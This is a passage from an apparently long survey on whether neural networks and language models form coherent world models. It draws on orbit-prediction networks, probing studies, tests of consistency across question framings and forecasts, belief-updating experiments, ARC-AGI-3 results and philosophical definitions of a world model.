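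The comparison with the oracle was also uneven, because the oracle received the planets' masses while the network received only two labeled points from each test system. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force on the planet is proportional to it. Since the masses varied by a factor of ten thousand, no one could have worked out the size of the force from the path alone. The missing masses don't explain the poor predictions for our own solar system, where the researchers rescaled the forces so that the planet's mass made no difference.

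In another version, the two bodies had similar masses and both moved visibly, so their paths did reveal the masses. The fitted formula was $m_1/e^r$. Vafa and colleagues call it nonsensical, and it is not Newton's law, but it does grow in proportion to one mass and shrink with distance.

### Damage from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a failure afterward may not reflect what the network had learned before. To test this, Internò and colleagues froze a 109-million-parameter orbit network and trained a linear probe to read the force from it. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91 on average. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so a good part of the first probe's accuracy came from what the network had computed. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05.

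They traced some of the damage to the deeper layers, which fine-tuning altered most. Individual neurons there became less informative about a planet's speed and distance but not about the star's mass. In the fine-tuning data they reproduced, every system had a star of the same mass, and they argue that training on such narrow data favored shortcuts. That explanation fits the test on our own solar system better than it fits the five formulas, because the systems used to derive those formulas had stars of many masses.

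The probe also had the advantage of learning from 10,000 examples, far more than the 1% of points on eight orbits that the original network received. It had trouble with two real planets. Its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its estimates for Uranus were off by about 70%. The probe's result and the original result could both be right, because the network may contain a decent estimate of the force but not use it when it learns a new task from a few examples.

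Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested several networks that predicted simulated supernovae badly. The best linear probe's estimates of the energy were off by 140%, but fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%. They conclude that the network learned the answer during fine-tuning.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighboring bins are no more similar than those for distant bins, so the network has to learn from examples which bins are close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained network's token vectors with an $R^2$ of only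 about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map of space cannot compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

This argument goes a little too far. The network chose the right bin out of 7,000 well enough to predict positions almost perfectly, so it must have represented space precisely somewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form or in later layers. But bins clearly make learning harder. In small experiments on points moving back and forth along a line, the error of the map followed

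$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52 \, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by 2.5, and the network needs about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it.

The network can instead be given the coordinates as continuous numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues found that it did worse because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

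Similar repairs work in other domains. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) used grids of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and the number of black cells around it. Their networks saw eight frames produced by an unfamiliar rule and had to predict the next eight without a mistake. A small transformer succeeded 26% of the time. When Guo and Liu added the colors of each cell's neighborhood from one frame earlier to that cell's token, the figure rose to 99.9%. The eight frames therefore contained enough evidence about the rule, and the first transformer failed because of how it received the information.

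With continuous coordinates and noise, the orbit network still did not become a Newtonian. What it learned depended on its *context length*, the number of past positions it could use. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position as

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \frac{\vec F}{m_1}\,\Delta t^2.$$

Two positions supply the first two terms, so the network only needs to compute the force. A network with a longer context can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the force and the ellipse's parameters, and report the best layer for each.

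| Context length | Force ($R^2$) | Shape and orientation of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Between these two lengths, the networks gradually became less Newtonian and more Keplerian. The Keplerian networks also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two positions. Selecting networks by predictive accuracy would therefore have favored the Keplerian ones.

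Much of the Newtonian result follows from the short context, because by the equation above, any network that predicts accurately from two positions has in effect worked out the force. Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by using one planet, one time step and a star whose pull never varied. They did not edit the force or the ellipse to see whether the predictions would change. They also did not fine-tune their networks on new tasks, so it is unknown whether the Newtonian network would pass the test that the original one failed.

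A network can fail a test for one world model and still have another. The Keplerian networks had a precise and coherent description of the whole orbit. When the star's pull is fixed, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel contain the same information as the planet's position and velocity. But someone who probed the networks only for forces would have found a mediocre $R^2$ of 0.9 and might have concluded that they relied on scattered heuristics.

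We don't yet know whether the original network had such a model, because Liu and colleagues looked for ellipses only in networks they had trained themselves. One could find out by fine-tuning the original network on labels that depend only on the orbit's size and shape, and checking whether it learns them from fewer examples than it needs for the force. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test can be used only on world models the tester has thought of. In Othello, they tried the legal moves after the boards had failed to describe how the networks generalize, and the legal moves described it better.

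## Asking language models the same thing in different ways

Researchers could compare the taxi and orbit networks with a known map or law, examine their activations, or train them further. These methods are often impossible to use on a general language model. Nobody has a list of every possible state of the things people write about, except in small puzzles such as the seating arrangements, and many companies keep their models' activations private. Outsiders can still ask a model many questions and check whether its answers are consistent, even when nobody knows the right answers.

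Suppose a model answers that the town of Birch is north of the town of Alder. A tester could reword the question and ask where someone in Alder should look for Birch. The tester could also ask a different question that depends on the same fact, such as whether a driver going from Alder to Birch at sunrise has the sun on the right. A third option is to change the fact and ask which way Birch would be if it were on the other side of Alder. The tester could also have the model act on its answer by steering a simulated car to Birch. A model that has only memorized a link between the two names and "north" might answer every rewording correctly but fail the other tests.

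In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (2025), Wolfram and Schein compared how OpenAI's GPT-4o answered reworded questions with how it answered different questions that depend on the same information. They looked at its mistakes, which are more informative here than its correct answers. Correct answers agree with each other because the world is consistent, even if a model has stored each one separately. But if a model places the town of Birch too far west, its directions to Birch from every other town should be wrong in matching ways, while errors in separately stored answers would not be expected to match.

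When Wolfram and Schein reworded or translated a prompt, GPT-4o made the same mistakes. But it often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. They conclude that the model's answers may not reflect "a single universal world model". Mistakes that persist across languages are unlikely to come from the wording alone, so the model had some stable information. The inconsistent answers could mean that it had several versions of that information, or one version that it used badly for some prompts. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models.

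### Agreement within and across framings

An invented example shows how to measure this. A model has learned about twelve towns, and a tester asks it for the direction from each town to every other, with eight compass points as the possible answers. In one framing, a tourist asks which way to drive. In the other, a storm is moving from the first town to the second, and the tester asks which way it is heading. The tester asks every question 100 times in each framing, each time in a new conversation.

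For one pair of towns, let $p_d$ be the share of the tourist answers that give direction $d$, and $q_d$ the share of the storm answers. The chance that two answers agree is then

$$\text{within the tourist framing: } \sum_d p_d^2, \qquad \text{across framings: } \sum_d p_d\,q_d.$$

The tester averages these over all pairs of towns, and averages the within-framing figure over the two framings. Three invented results would suggest different things:

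| Agreement within framings | Agreement across framings | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | Fragments, with a different stable answer in each framing |
| 30% | 28% | No stable answer |
| 95% | 94% | Unity, with the same stable answer in both framings |

Agreement across framings can't exceed the average agreement within them, because $p_d q_d \le (p_d^2 + q_d^2)/2$. If agreement within framings is 30%, then 28% across them is close to the maximum, and the framing makes hardly any difference. Agreement of 20% across framings is far below the maximum when agreement within them is 95%, and is not much above the 12.5% that random guesses would produce.

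A model with the result in the middle row could still have a coarse map. It might represent only that Birch is somewhere to the north, and choose evenly between northwest, north and northeast. Its answers would then agree 33% of the time. A model that guessed among all eight directions would agree much less often, so the tester should check which answers came up as well as how often they matched. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) similarly warns that if several probes for the same belief conflict badly, the model may have no such belief, or the probes may have found the wrong heuristics.

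Stored answers also repeat, so high agreement isn't enough to show that a model has a map. A model with one list of directions for tourists and another for storms could produce the top row without any map, and a single list could produce the bottom row. The tester has to check whether the answers within each framing fit together. Suppose the model also gives distances, and places Birch 30 kilometers north of Alder and Cedar 40 kilometers east of Birch. Cedar must then be 50 kilometers northeast of Alder. If the model answers "20 kilometers southwest" a hundred times out of a hundred, its answers are repeatable but can't all fit on one map.

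Twelve towns form 66 pairs, each with a distance and a direction, which makes 132 answers. A map determines all of them with 22 numbers, two coordinates for each town except the one at the origin. The other 110 answers must be consistent with those 22 numbers, so a model without a map has many chances to give answers that contradict each other.

A model that had stored only a list of correct distances would still pass, because the real towns do fit on a map. The tester can get around this by adding a new town, whose distances the model cannot have stored. If the new town, Dale, is 60 kilometers south of Cedar, the map places it 50 kilometers southeast of Alder. If the model has a separate map for each framing, its answers to such questions should fit the map for the framing used, and they should still differ between framings. That would be much better evidence of a fragmented world model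 than the 95% and 20% alone.

### Forecasts that repeat but do not add up

The same distinction appears in forecasts of stock returns. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They divided the possible returns into four bins and asked about all 14 nontrivial combinations of them, each in a separate conversation. For the answers to be consistent, the probabilities of two neighboring bins, for example, must add up to the probability that the return falls in either one.

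In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighboring bins but 0.8167 for both together, which is 0.0334 too high. The smallest repair is to change each of the three numbers by a third of that, or about 0.011. Andrews and Sarkar use the size of this repair as their measure of incoherence:

$$\ell(p) = \min_{\text{coherent } q}\ \max_i\ |p_i - q_i|,$$

where $p$ is the set of stated probabilities and $q$ any set that obeys the laws of probability. They prove that $\ell(p)$ is also the profit per dollar staked that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. Such a set of bets is a *Dutch book*. Since the measure does not depend on what the stock did, it also works for forecasts about years that haven't happened yet.

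The 15 models were Claude Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5; GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-OSS-120B and 20B; Gemini 3.5 Flash; Llama 4 Maverick; DeepSeek V4 Flash; Qwen3-235B; and Mistral Small 3.2. The average repair ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, so the newest models were not the most coherent. However, each model used its default reasoning settings, which may have affected the ranking. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), models obeyed the axioms of rational choice substantially better when they reasoned more.

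GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, and averaging its answers made them only slightly more coherent, so its contradictions were mostly stable rather than random. They were also small, since moving its probabilities by an average of a fifth of a percentage point would have made them consistent with one another. Its separate answers therefore come close to a single forecast, whereas no single forecast comes close to matching all of Mistral Small 3.2's answers.

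When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished. The experiment can't show whether the model has one forecast that it reports imprecisely when asked the questions separately, or whether it adjusts the numbers to fit when they are side by side. The second would be similar to how Sommer and Lombrozo's participants wanted to revise their answers about whales after seeing them together.

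Irrelevant remarks made the answers less coherent. One prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and another that the user's gut feeling was a probability of "around 70%". If such a number pulls the forecasts for an event and for its opposite toward 70%, the two will add up to more than 100%. Adding the remark to only one prompt resembles a test of rewording, but the effect is clearest across questions whose answers constrain each other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) runs the two kinds of test separately. It first checks whether an event gets the same probability when it is described differently, and then whether the probabilities of different events are consistent with each other.

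Among the 15 models, the more coherent ones were usually more accurate, though coherence does not guarantee accuracy. In contrast, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied a concept across related prompts and found that more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes, after accounting for their benchmark scores.

### Pulleys that are connected but do no work

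Changing the facts of a problem shows whether a model's answer depends on them. Robertson and Wolff (2025) did this with pulley systems in *LLM world models are mental*. They tested GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 with vision, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. The models received the computer code for a diagram rather than the picture, and had to estimate the system's mechanical advantage, or how many times it multiplies the force on the rope.

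The true mechanical advantage was always between 1 and 5, and the models got it exactly right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys, although some pulleys only redirected the rope and added no mechanical advantage. Once Robertson and Wolff controlled for the number of pulleys and other features, a higher true mechanical advantage did not raise the estimates of any model except GPT-4o. The models seem to have used a pulley-counting heuristic.

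In a second experiment, each model received two diagrams of the same parts, arranged as a working system in one and placed randomly in the other. The models identified the working system 80.7% of the time, but their explanations did not match their choices. GPT-4's explanation for one correct choice was that the working system had more pulleys, but both diagrams had three.

In the third experiment, Robertson and Wolff rearranged each working system so that its parts were still connected but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which had averaged 82% with the jumbled diagrams, averaged 50.8%, no better than chance.

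They also swapped the left and right diagrams. A model with a definite picture of the two systems, even a mistaken one, should choose the same system after the swap, and so do equally well or badly on both versions of a pair. Across the 30 pairs, the correlation between the two scores was −0.28 for both models, which is not reliably different from zero. So there is no sign that these models had a stable but wrong idea of how force moved through each system. The models could tell orderly diagrams from scattered ones, which might reflect a very coarse model of pulleys or just a heuristic for spotting disorder.

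People are also sensitive to small changes in wording. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing single words in everyday reasoning problems could make both people and language models more or less accurate, even when the problems seemed to need the same world model. When the researchers repeated questions that people had got wrong, accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. So a model that does not repeat its mistakes perfectly is no worse than a person in that respect.

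### Beliefs, updates and bets

A model can also give one probability and then act as if it believed another. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. Newer models have since overtaken all seven.

They first looked at how the models changed their estimates. A model saw some of a patient's measurements and estimated the probability of diabetes, then saw the rest and estimated it again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be if the patient did or didn't have diabetes. By Bayes' rule, these answers determine what the second estimate should be. If the first estimate is 30% and the new measurements are three times as likely with diabetes as without it, the second should be

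$$\frac{3 \times 0.3}{3 \times 0.3 + 0.7} \approx 56\%.$$

The second estimate typically differed from the one that Bayes' rule required by about 24 percentage points for Llama, the most consistent model, and 50 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this gap may come from bad answers to the likelihood question, since it is strange to ask how likely a whole set of measurements is. But for every model except GPT-4o, the estimate calculated by Bayes' rule predicted the actual diagnosis better than the model's own second estimate did. The models' answers about likelihood therefore contained useful information that they didn't use when they revised their estimates, and fragmentation in people can look similar.

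Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. The models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. But according to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models playing repeated games could update their beliefs in an approximately Bayesian way, but did so less well as the interaction went on.

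In their second experiment, Pal and colleagues asked the models about open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then gave the models the market's probability and asked them to bet. A model that puts the chance at 70% should bet on "yes" if the market's probability is 50%. No model bet in line with its stated beliefs more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against theirs.

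A sensible forecaster might treat the market's probability as evidence and move toward it. That could explain small bets, but not bets on the wrong side. A forecaster who averages their own 70% with the market's 50% gets 60%, which is above the market, so they should still bet on "yes".

The models bet consistently when Pal and colleagues gave them two goals, one in which every dollar counted equally and one that called for more caution about losses. The directions of the bets under the two goals correlated at about 85% to 90%. This looks like the top row of the invented example, because the bets agreed with each other but not with the models' stated beliefs. It doesn't yet show that the models had a second set of beliefs for betting, because a simple rule, such as always betting on the outcome the market favors, would also produce consistent bets. To tell these explanations apart, one could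 change the market's probability and see whether a model switches sides at a point that depends on the question.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers another way to check whether a model acts on the probability it states. Smolin and Wilder argue that the belief an agent acts on should contain all the information about the outcome that the agent uses. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of disease but recommends tests mainly for those who turn out to be ill. The model must have used information about the disease that was not included in its stated probability.

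### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for a single belief behind many different answers. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and three sizes of Gemma 3. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, which player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Each topic had 500 cases, and each case came with 16 prompts. In three of them, worded differently, the models had to estimate how likely something was, and in the other 13 they had to make a decision.

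Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. Suppose a bet wins $r$ points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. With probability $p$, the bet is worth taking when

$$p\,r - (1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

When $r = 2$, the threshold is one third, so the model should make the same decisions whether we tell it to act if the probability is above 33.3% or tell it that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

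Smolin and Wilder then gave each case one number $z$ between 0 and 1, standing for the model's degree of belief, and assumed that each decision depended on it in a simple way:

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{yes}) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

Each prompt $j$ has its own $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, but every prompt about a case shares the same $z$. Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from the model's probability answers and used it to predict the decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions still worked well on a framing and a topic that they had not used to fit the formula.

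Framing effects were strong in weaker models and largely absent in the strongest. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to say "yes" when the choice was a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to switching its answer at the threshold it was given. The weaker models' answers to different framings still rose and fell together. Some apparent conflicts of belief may therefore come from difficulty turning one belief into a number or a decision. This may also partly explain Pal and colleagues' results.

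Smolin and Wilder also gave each case two numbers instead of one, and the predictions did not noticeably improve. A second number should have helped if the models had used one belief to state probabilities and an unrelated one to make decisions, so this is good evidence against that kind of fragmentation in these tasks. But each prompt contained the full description of the case, so a model could form the same belief from it each time without having stored anything.

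The experiment also tests only whether answers about the same fact agree, not whether answers about different facts are consistent with each other. The Werewolf prompts asked about one target player at a time, so a model could be consistent about each player and still give three players in the same game a 60% chance each of being the only werewolf. Andrews and Sarkar's method would detect this, because the three probabilities add up to more than 100%.

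Agreement between a model's answers is harder to measure when the model writes out its reasoning first. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two runs of one model can therefore reach different beliefs from the same evidence. If a tester uses one piece of reasoning for all the answers within a framing but a new piece for each framing, the model will look more fragmented than it is.

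### Secrets that change during a game

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could keep a choice in mind without writing it down. In a version of twenty questions, the model secretly chose one of ten numbers or one of ten things, and another model tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had chosen. This question did not appear in the main game, so it could not affect later answers.

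The table shows how often the choice changed from one turn to the next and how many games contained contradictory answers, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Numbers: choice changed | Numbers: games with a contradiction | Things: choice changed | Things: games with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
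| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

Almost every game included at least one change. When the chosen item was written in the conversation, the models kept to it.

GPT-4o could have produced its results without losing track of the game. It may never have chosen an item, and instead picked one that fitted all its previous answers whenever someone asked. To do that without contradicting itself, it would have had to keep track of which items were still possible, which is the state that matters to the person guessing. DeepSeek-v3.1's results are stronger evidence that it lost track, because its answers often contradicted each other.

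Luo and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its choice stable. After training, the choice changed on 14% of turns instead of 37%, but every game still contained a contradiction. A model can therefore give a stable answer to "what did you choose?" and still give other answers that contradict it.

Unlike questions about real towns, these games have no fact for the model to learn in advance, so the model has to make a choice and keep to it. They still show that a tester who invents a world for a model should write the facts into the prompt. Otherwise, the model's answers might change because it has no record of those facts rather than because it lacks a world model.

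### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

When a question is about a familiar subject, a model may have memorized the answer. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) makes this less likely by using new games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, designed these turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the goal and the rules. Later levels use the same rules in new ways. People can solve all the games.

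In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to explain these scores. The models often identified what one action did, such as rotating an object, but not how that effect helped to reach the goal.

Opus and GPT-5.5 also failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on one wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but did not commit to any. The same near-zero score could therefore come from a wrong model or from no stable model. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter until the second level. Success on one level is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rules, and success on later levels is better evidence.

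By September, the scores were very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its hidden reasoning between actions. As in twenty questions, a model can work out something useful and then lose it if nothing preserves it. The setup had also mattered in July, when OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that changing two settings tripled the company's results.

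ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all in November. These scores seem to come from the more helpful setup, since the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%. Smaller recent models still score far lower, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

Random actions could also solve some levels, but only after many attempts. In the setup that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its notes recorded where objects were, what the controls did, and plans several steps long. In another setup that let it run code, it wrote programs that simulated a game and checked their predictions against what happened. This is strong evidence that Astra builds a working model of a new game, including its transitions, and uses that model to act. These results count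 against the claim that current language models can only retrieve stored associations.

The games are small and follow fixed rules, and Astra could write down the state of each one. They do not test whether a model's knowledge of geography, medicine or physics from training forms a single world model. A system could build a single good model of each game and still give tourists and storm watchers different directions.

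Some recent systems still struggle to write out a model in full. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) asked five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to turn descriptions of games into runnable world models. Of the 134 world models that ran, only 28 exactly matched the reference version's structure, and the most common error was adding structure that did not belong. With identical prompts and randomness set to zero, only 4 of the 45 combinations of language model and game matched the reference on all three attempts. An extra part may be harmless, so some of the world models that didn't match could still predict every move correctly. Running them on the same sequences of moves would show which differences matter.

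## How much coherence is enough

Whether a world model with a superfluous part still counts as a world model depends on what we require of one. Proposed requirements range from a representation that holds up everywhere to any pattern that helps an observer predict the system. We can compare these requirements using two cases. Lewis found his way around Princeton with beliefs about its layout that could not all be true, but he still knew something about that layout. The network that has stored all 992 routes through the two-district town has no record of where the driver is and represents nothing about the town's layout. If a requirement puts both cases in the same class, we can't use it to distinguish a fragmented world model from an absent one.

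### A model that holds everywhere

In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities in some part of the world. He says they can leave out a lot but must be trustworthy. His examples include the ant, which tracks its location as it wanders and can therefore go straight home, and Alan Turing's chess program from the 1940s, which updated a record of the board after every move.

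Marcus argues that language models never form a proper world model of anything. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but then tried to make that move in a game. It also described the American comedian Harry Shearer as British, although information about his birthplace was easy to find. According to Marcus, it may get such a fact right one day and wrong the next, depending on small details of the context.

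The best argument for this standard is that we want a world model for situations nobody has tested. A representation that can fail without warning is of little use there, however good it is the rest of the time.

The standard is less useful for telling a fragmented model from no model, because Lewis and the table of routes both fail it. Lewis fails because his beliefs about the railroad changed with where he stood. ChatGPT's illegal move doesn't show that it had no model of chess either. Stalnaker's chess player plays well and explains badly, while ChatGPT explained the rules well and played badly, which would also fit a system with a good account of the rules but a poor record of the board. Marcus's examples come from models of 2025 or earlier. The notes that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing unfamiliar games seem to meet his definition, at least for the length of a game.

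Marcus's definition is also less strict than it sounds, because "some slice of the world" could be small. The network with two conflicting maps has a persistent, stable and updatable model of Oldtown, but not of the whole town. Two people could apply the definition to this network and reach different conclusions only because they chose different slices, so a tester has to name the slice before testing.

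Marcus also objects that nobody can point to the place in a language model that holds everything it knows about a particular person. This objection is about how hard the model is to interpret, which is separate from whether it is reliable. Researchers have found and edited such places in small networks, and Marcus accepts the Othello board as one solid result.

### More or less of a model

The philosopher Ben Levinstein takes a graded view of the models inside language models. In *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, published in Communications of the ACM, he describes them as abstract hypotheses about how some parts of the world work. "They aren't master world models", he says, and they operate alongside shallower heuristics.

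The way networks learn supports this view. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned modular addition, which is addition as on a clock face. It first memorized its training examples, getting all of them right and most others wrong. Later it learned a general method that treats numbers as positions on a circle, and then it lost the memorized answers. In between, it had some of each, so it would be arbitrary to pick an exact moment when it acquired a model.

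Communications of the ACM reports a similar progression in a language model that Charles Jin of MIT trained on programs for a simple simulated robot. At first the model wrote random instructions. Halfway through training it had the grammar right, and about three-quarters of the way through it wrote correct programs for more than 90% of prompts. A probe could read the robot's position and direction from the model. To check that the probe was not computing these itself, Jin changed the meaning of the instructions. The probe's readings did not change to match the new meanings, which suggests that the language model was tracking the robot's position and direction.

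A graded standard can also describe a system that has two facts but can't combine them. The same article describes experiments by Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University, which asked models for the mother of the singer of "Superstition". The models readily found Stevie Wonder, but sometimes this information didn't move through the layers quickly enough for them to find his mother. Bigger models had more layers but tended to use the first half of them for a single fact. Such a model might answer each question correctly when asked separately but fail the combined question, without having two conflicting models of the world.

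Under this standard, Lewis gets a middling grade and the table of routes a very low one, which seems right. One objection is that almost everything gets some grade. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that a Roomba robot vacuum may meet some of their conditions for representation to some degree. They reply that language models meet them to a higher degree, which is reasonable but leaves open what degree is enough.

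In practice, a single grade can also hide very different faults. The network with the misplaced bridge and the network with two conflicting maps might make the same number of mistakes. A driver could correct for the misplaced bridge by learning one fact, but to correct for the conflicting maps, the driver would have to know which one the network was using. Separate grades for each district and for trips between districts are therefore more informative.

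### Enough for the job

Another approach requires a model to capture only the distinctions that a particular use needs. One definition that Mitchell quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* requires a world model to preserve the environment's causal structure only as far as the agent's tasks demand. Andreas similarly recommends stating which questions a model can help answer and how much work it takes to get the answers.

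A world model that meets this standard can be very small. Li and colleagues discuss a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the writer felt positive or negative, and under their definition that neuron's value is a world model of the writer's state of mind. It leaves out nearly everything about the writer, but a city map also leaves out nearly everything about the city, and no map would count as a model if we required it to capture every distinction in its domain.

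Under this standard, a tester can choose the use to fit the result. The table of routes makes every distinction needed for the 992 ordinary trips, with no roadwork, while Lewis fails if the use is drawing a plan of Princeton. A tester who chose those uses would conclude that the table has a model and Lewis doesn't. To avoid this, the tester has to fix the use in advance and include some detours in it. Li and colleagues make a related point when they say that the crucial question is often whether good performance has any chance of extending beyond the current test cases.

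Mitchell (2025), *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, starts from definitions of this kind but adds that a world model should also capture causes, be compressed, and be easy for the system to use. Mitchell shared the doubt about the nonlinear probes in the first Othello experiments, but was persuaded by the linear probes for "mine" and "yours", and became more convinced after trying and failing, with collaborators, to disprove the result.

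The report that Othello-GPT uses a bag of heuristics then raised a new doubt. Mitchell argues that, if the report is right, the network is more like Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions with circles moving on other circles, than like a modern orrery. The network would predict well but be hard to use for other questions, such as how to play on a ten-by-ten board. In February 2025, Mitchell concluded that there was no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in large language models, though there was some in networks trained on narrow domains.

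Mitchell doesn't require perfect coherence, and thinks that people probably mix abstract models with heuristics too. On this view, people may rely more on compact models because their memory, speed and energy are limited, whereas a large network can store an enormous number of special rules.

Ptolemy's system is clumsy but not fragmented, since it gives each planet one place in the sky at any time. So Mitchell's doubt is about compactness rather than coherence. The ten-by-ten board is also a harsh test, because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and could not play there without more training, whatever world model it had.

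### A low bar and two higher ones

In their survey of the debate in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) start with a minimal definition of a world model and then ask whether to require more. Under this definition, a world model must preserve the structure of the things, relations or processes it represents, and the system's success must depend on that structure. They think Othello-GPT meets this definition.

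They leave open whether a world model should also be coherent across its whole domain, and whether the system should be able to run it "offline", trying out possible futures before it acts. They see no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves before choosing one. It helps to separate these questions because people who disagree about whether Othello-GPT has a world model may agree about what it does but apply different standards.

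Millière and Buckner also doubt that Othello-GPT is globally coherent, because it seems to use many local and sometimes conflicting rules. That inference is weaker, since the rules seem to contribute to a single representation of the board. Quanta Magazine draws a similar conclusion by comparing researchers looking for a world model to the blind men who each touch part of an elephant and report a snake, a tree or a rope. It suggests that the researchers find such fragments instead of a whole elephant. The parable fits this conclusion poorly, because its elephant is whole and only the men's reports are fragmentary.

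Each of Lewis's fragments meets the minimal definition of a world model, but together they fail the test of global coherence. The table of routes is harder to classify. Each stored route is a list of turns that mirrors the streets along the way, and the driver's success depends on it. On a generous reading, the table could therefore count as 992 tiny world models, so the minimal definition needs to set a minimum size for a model.

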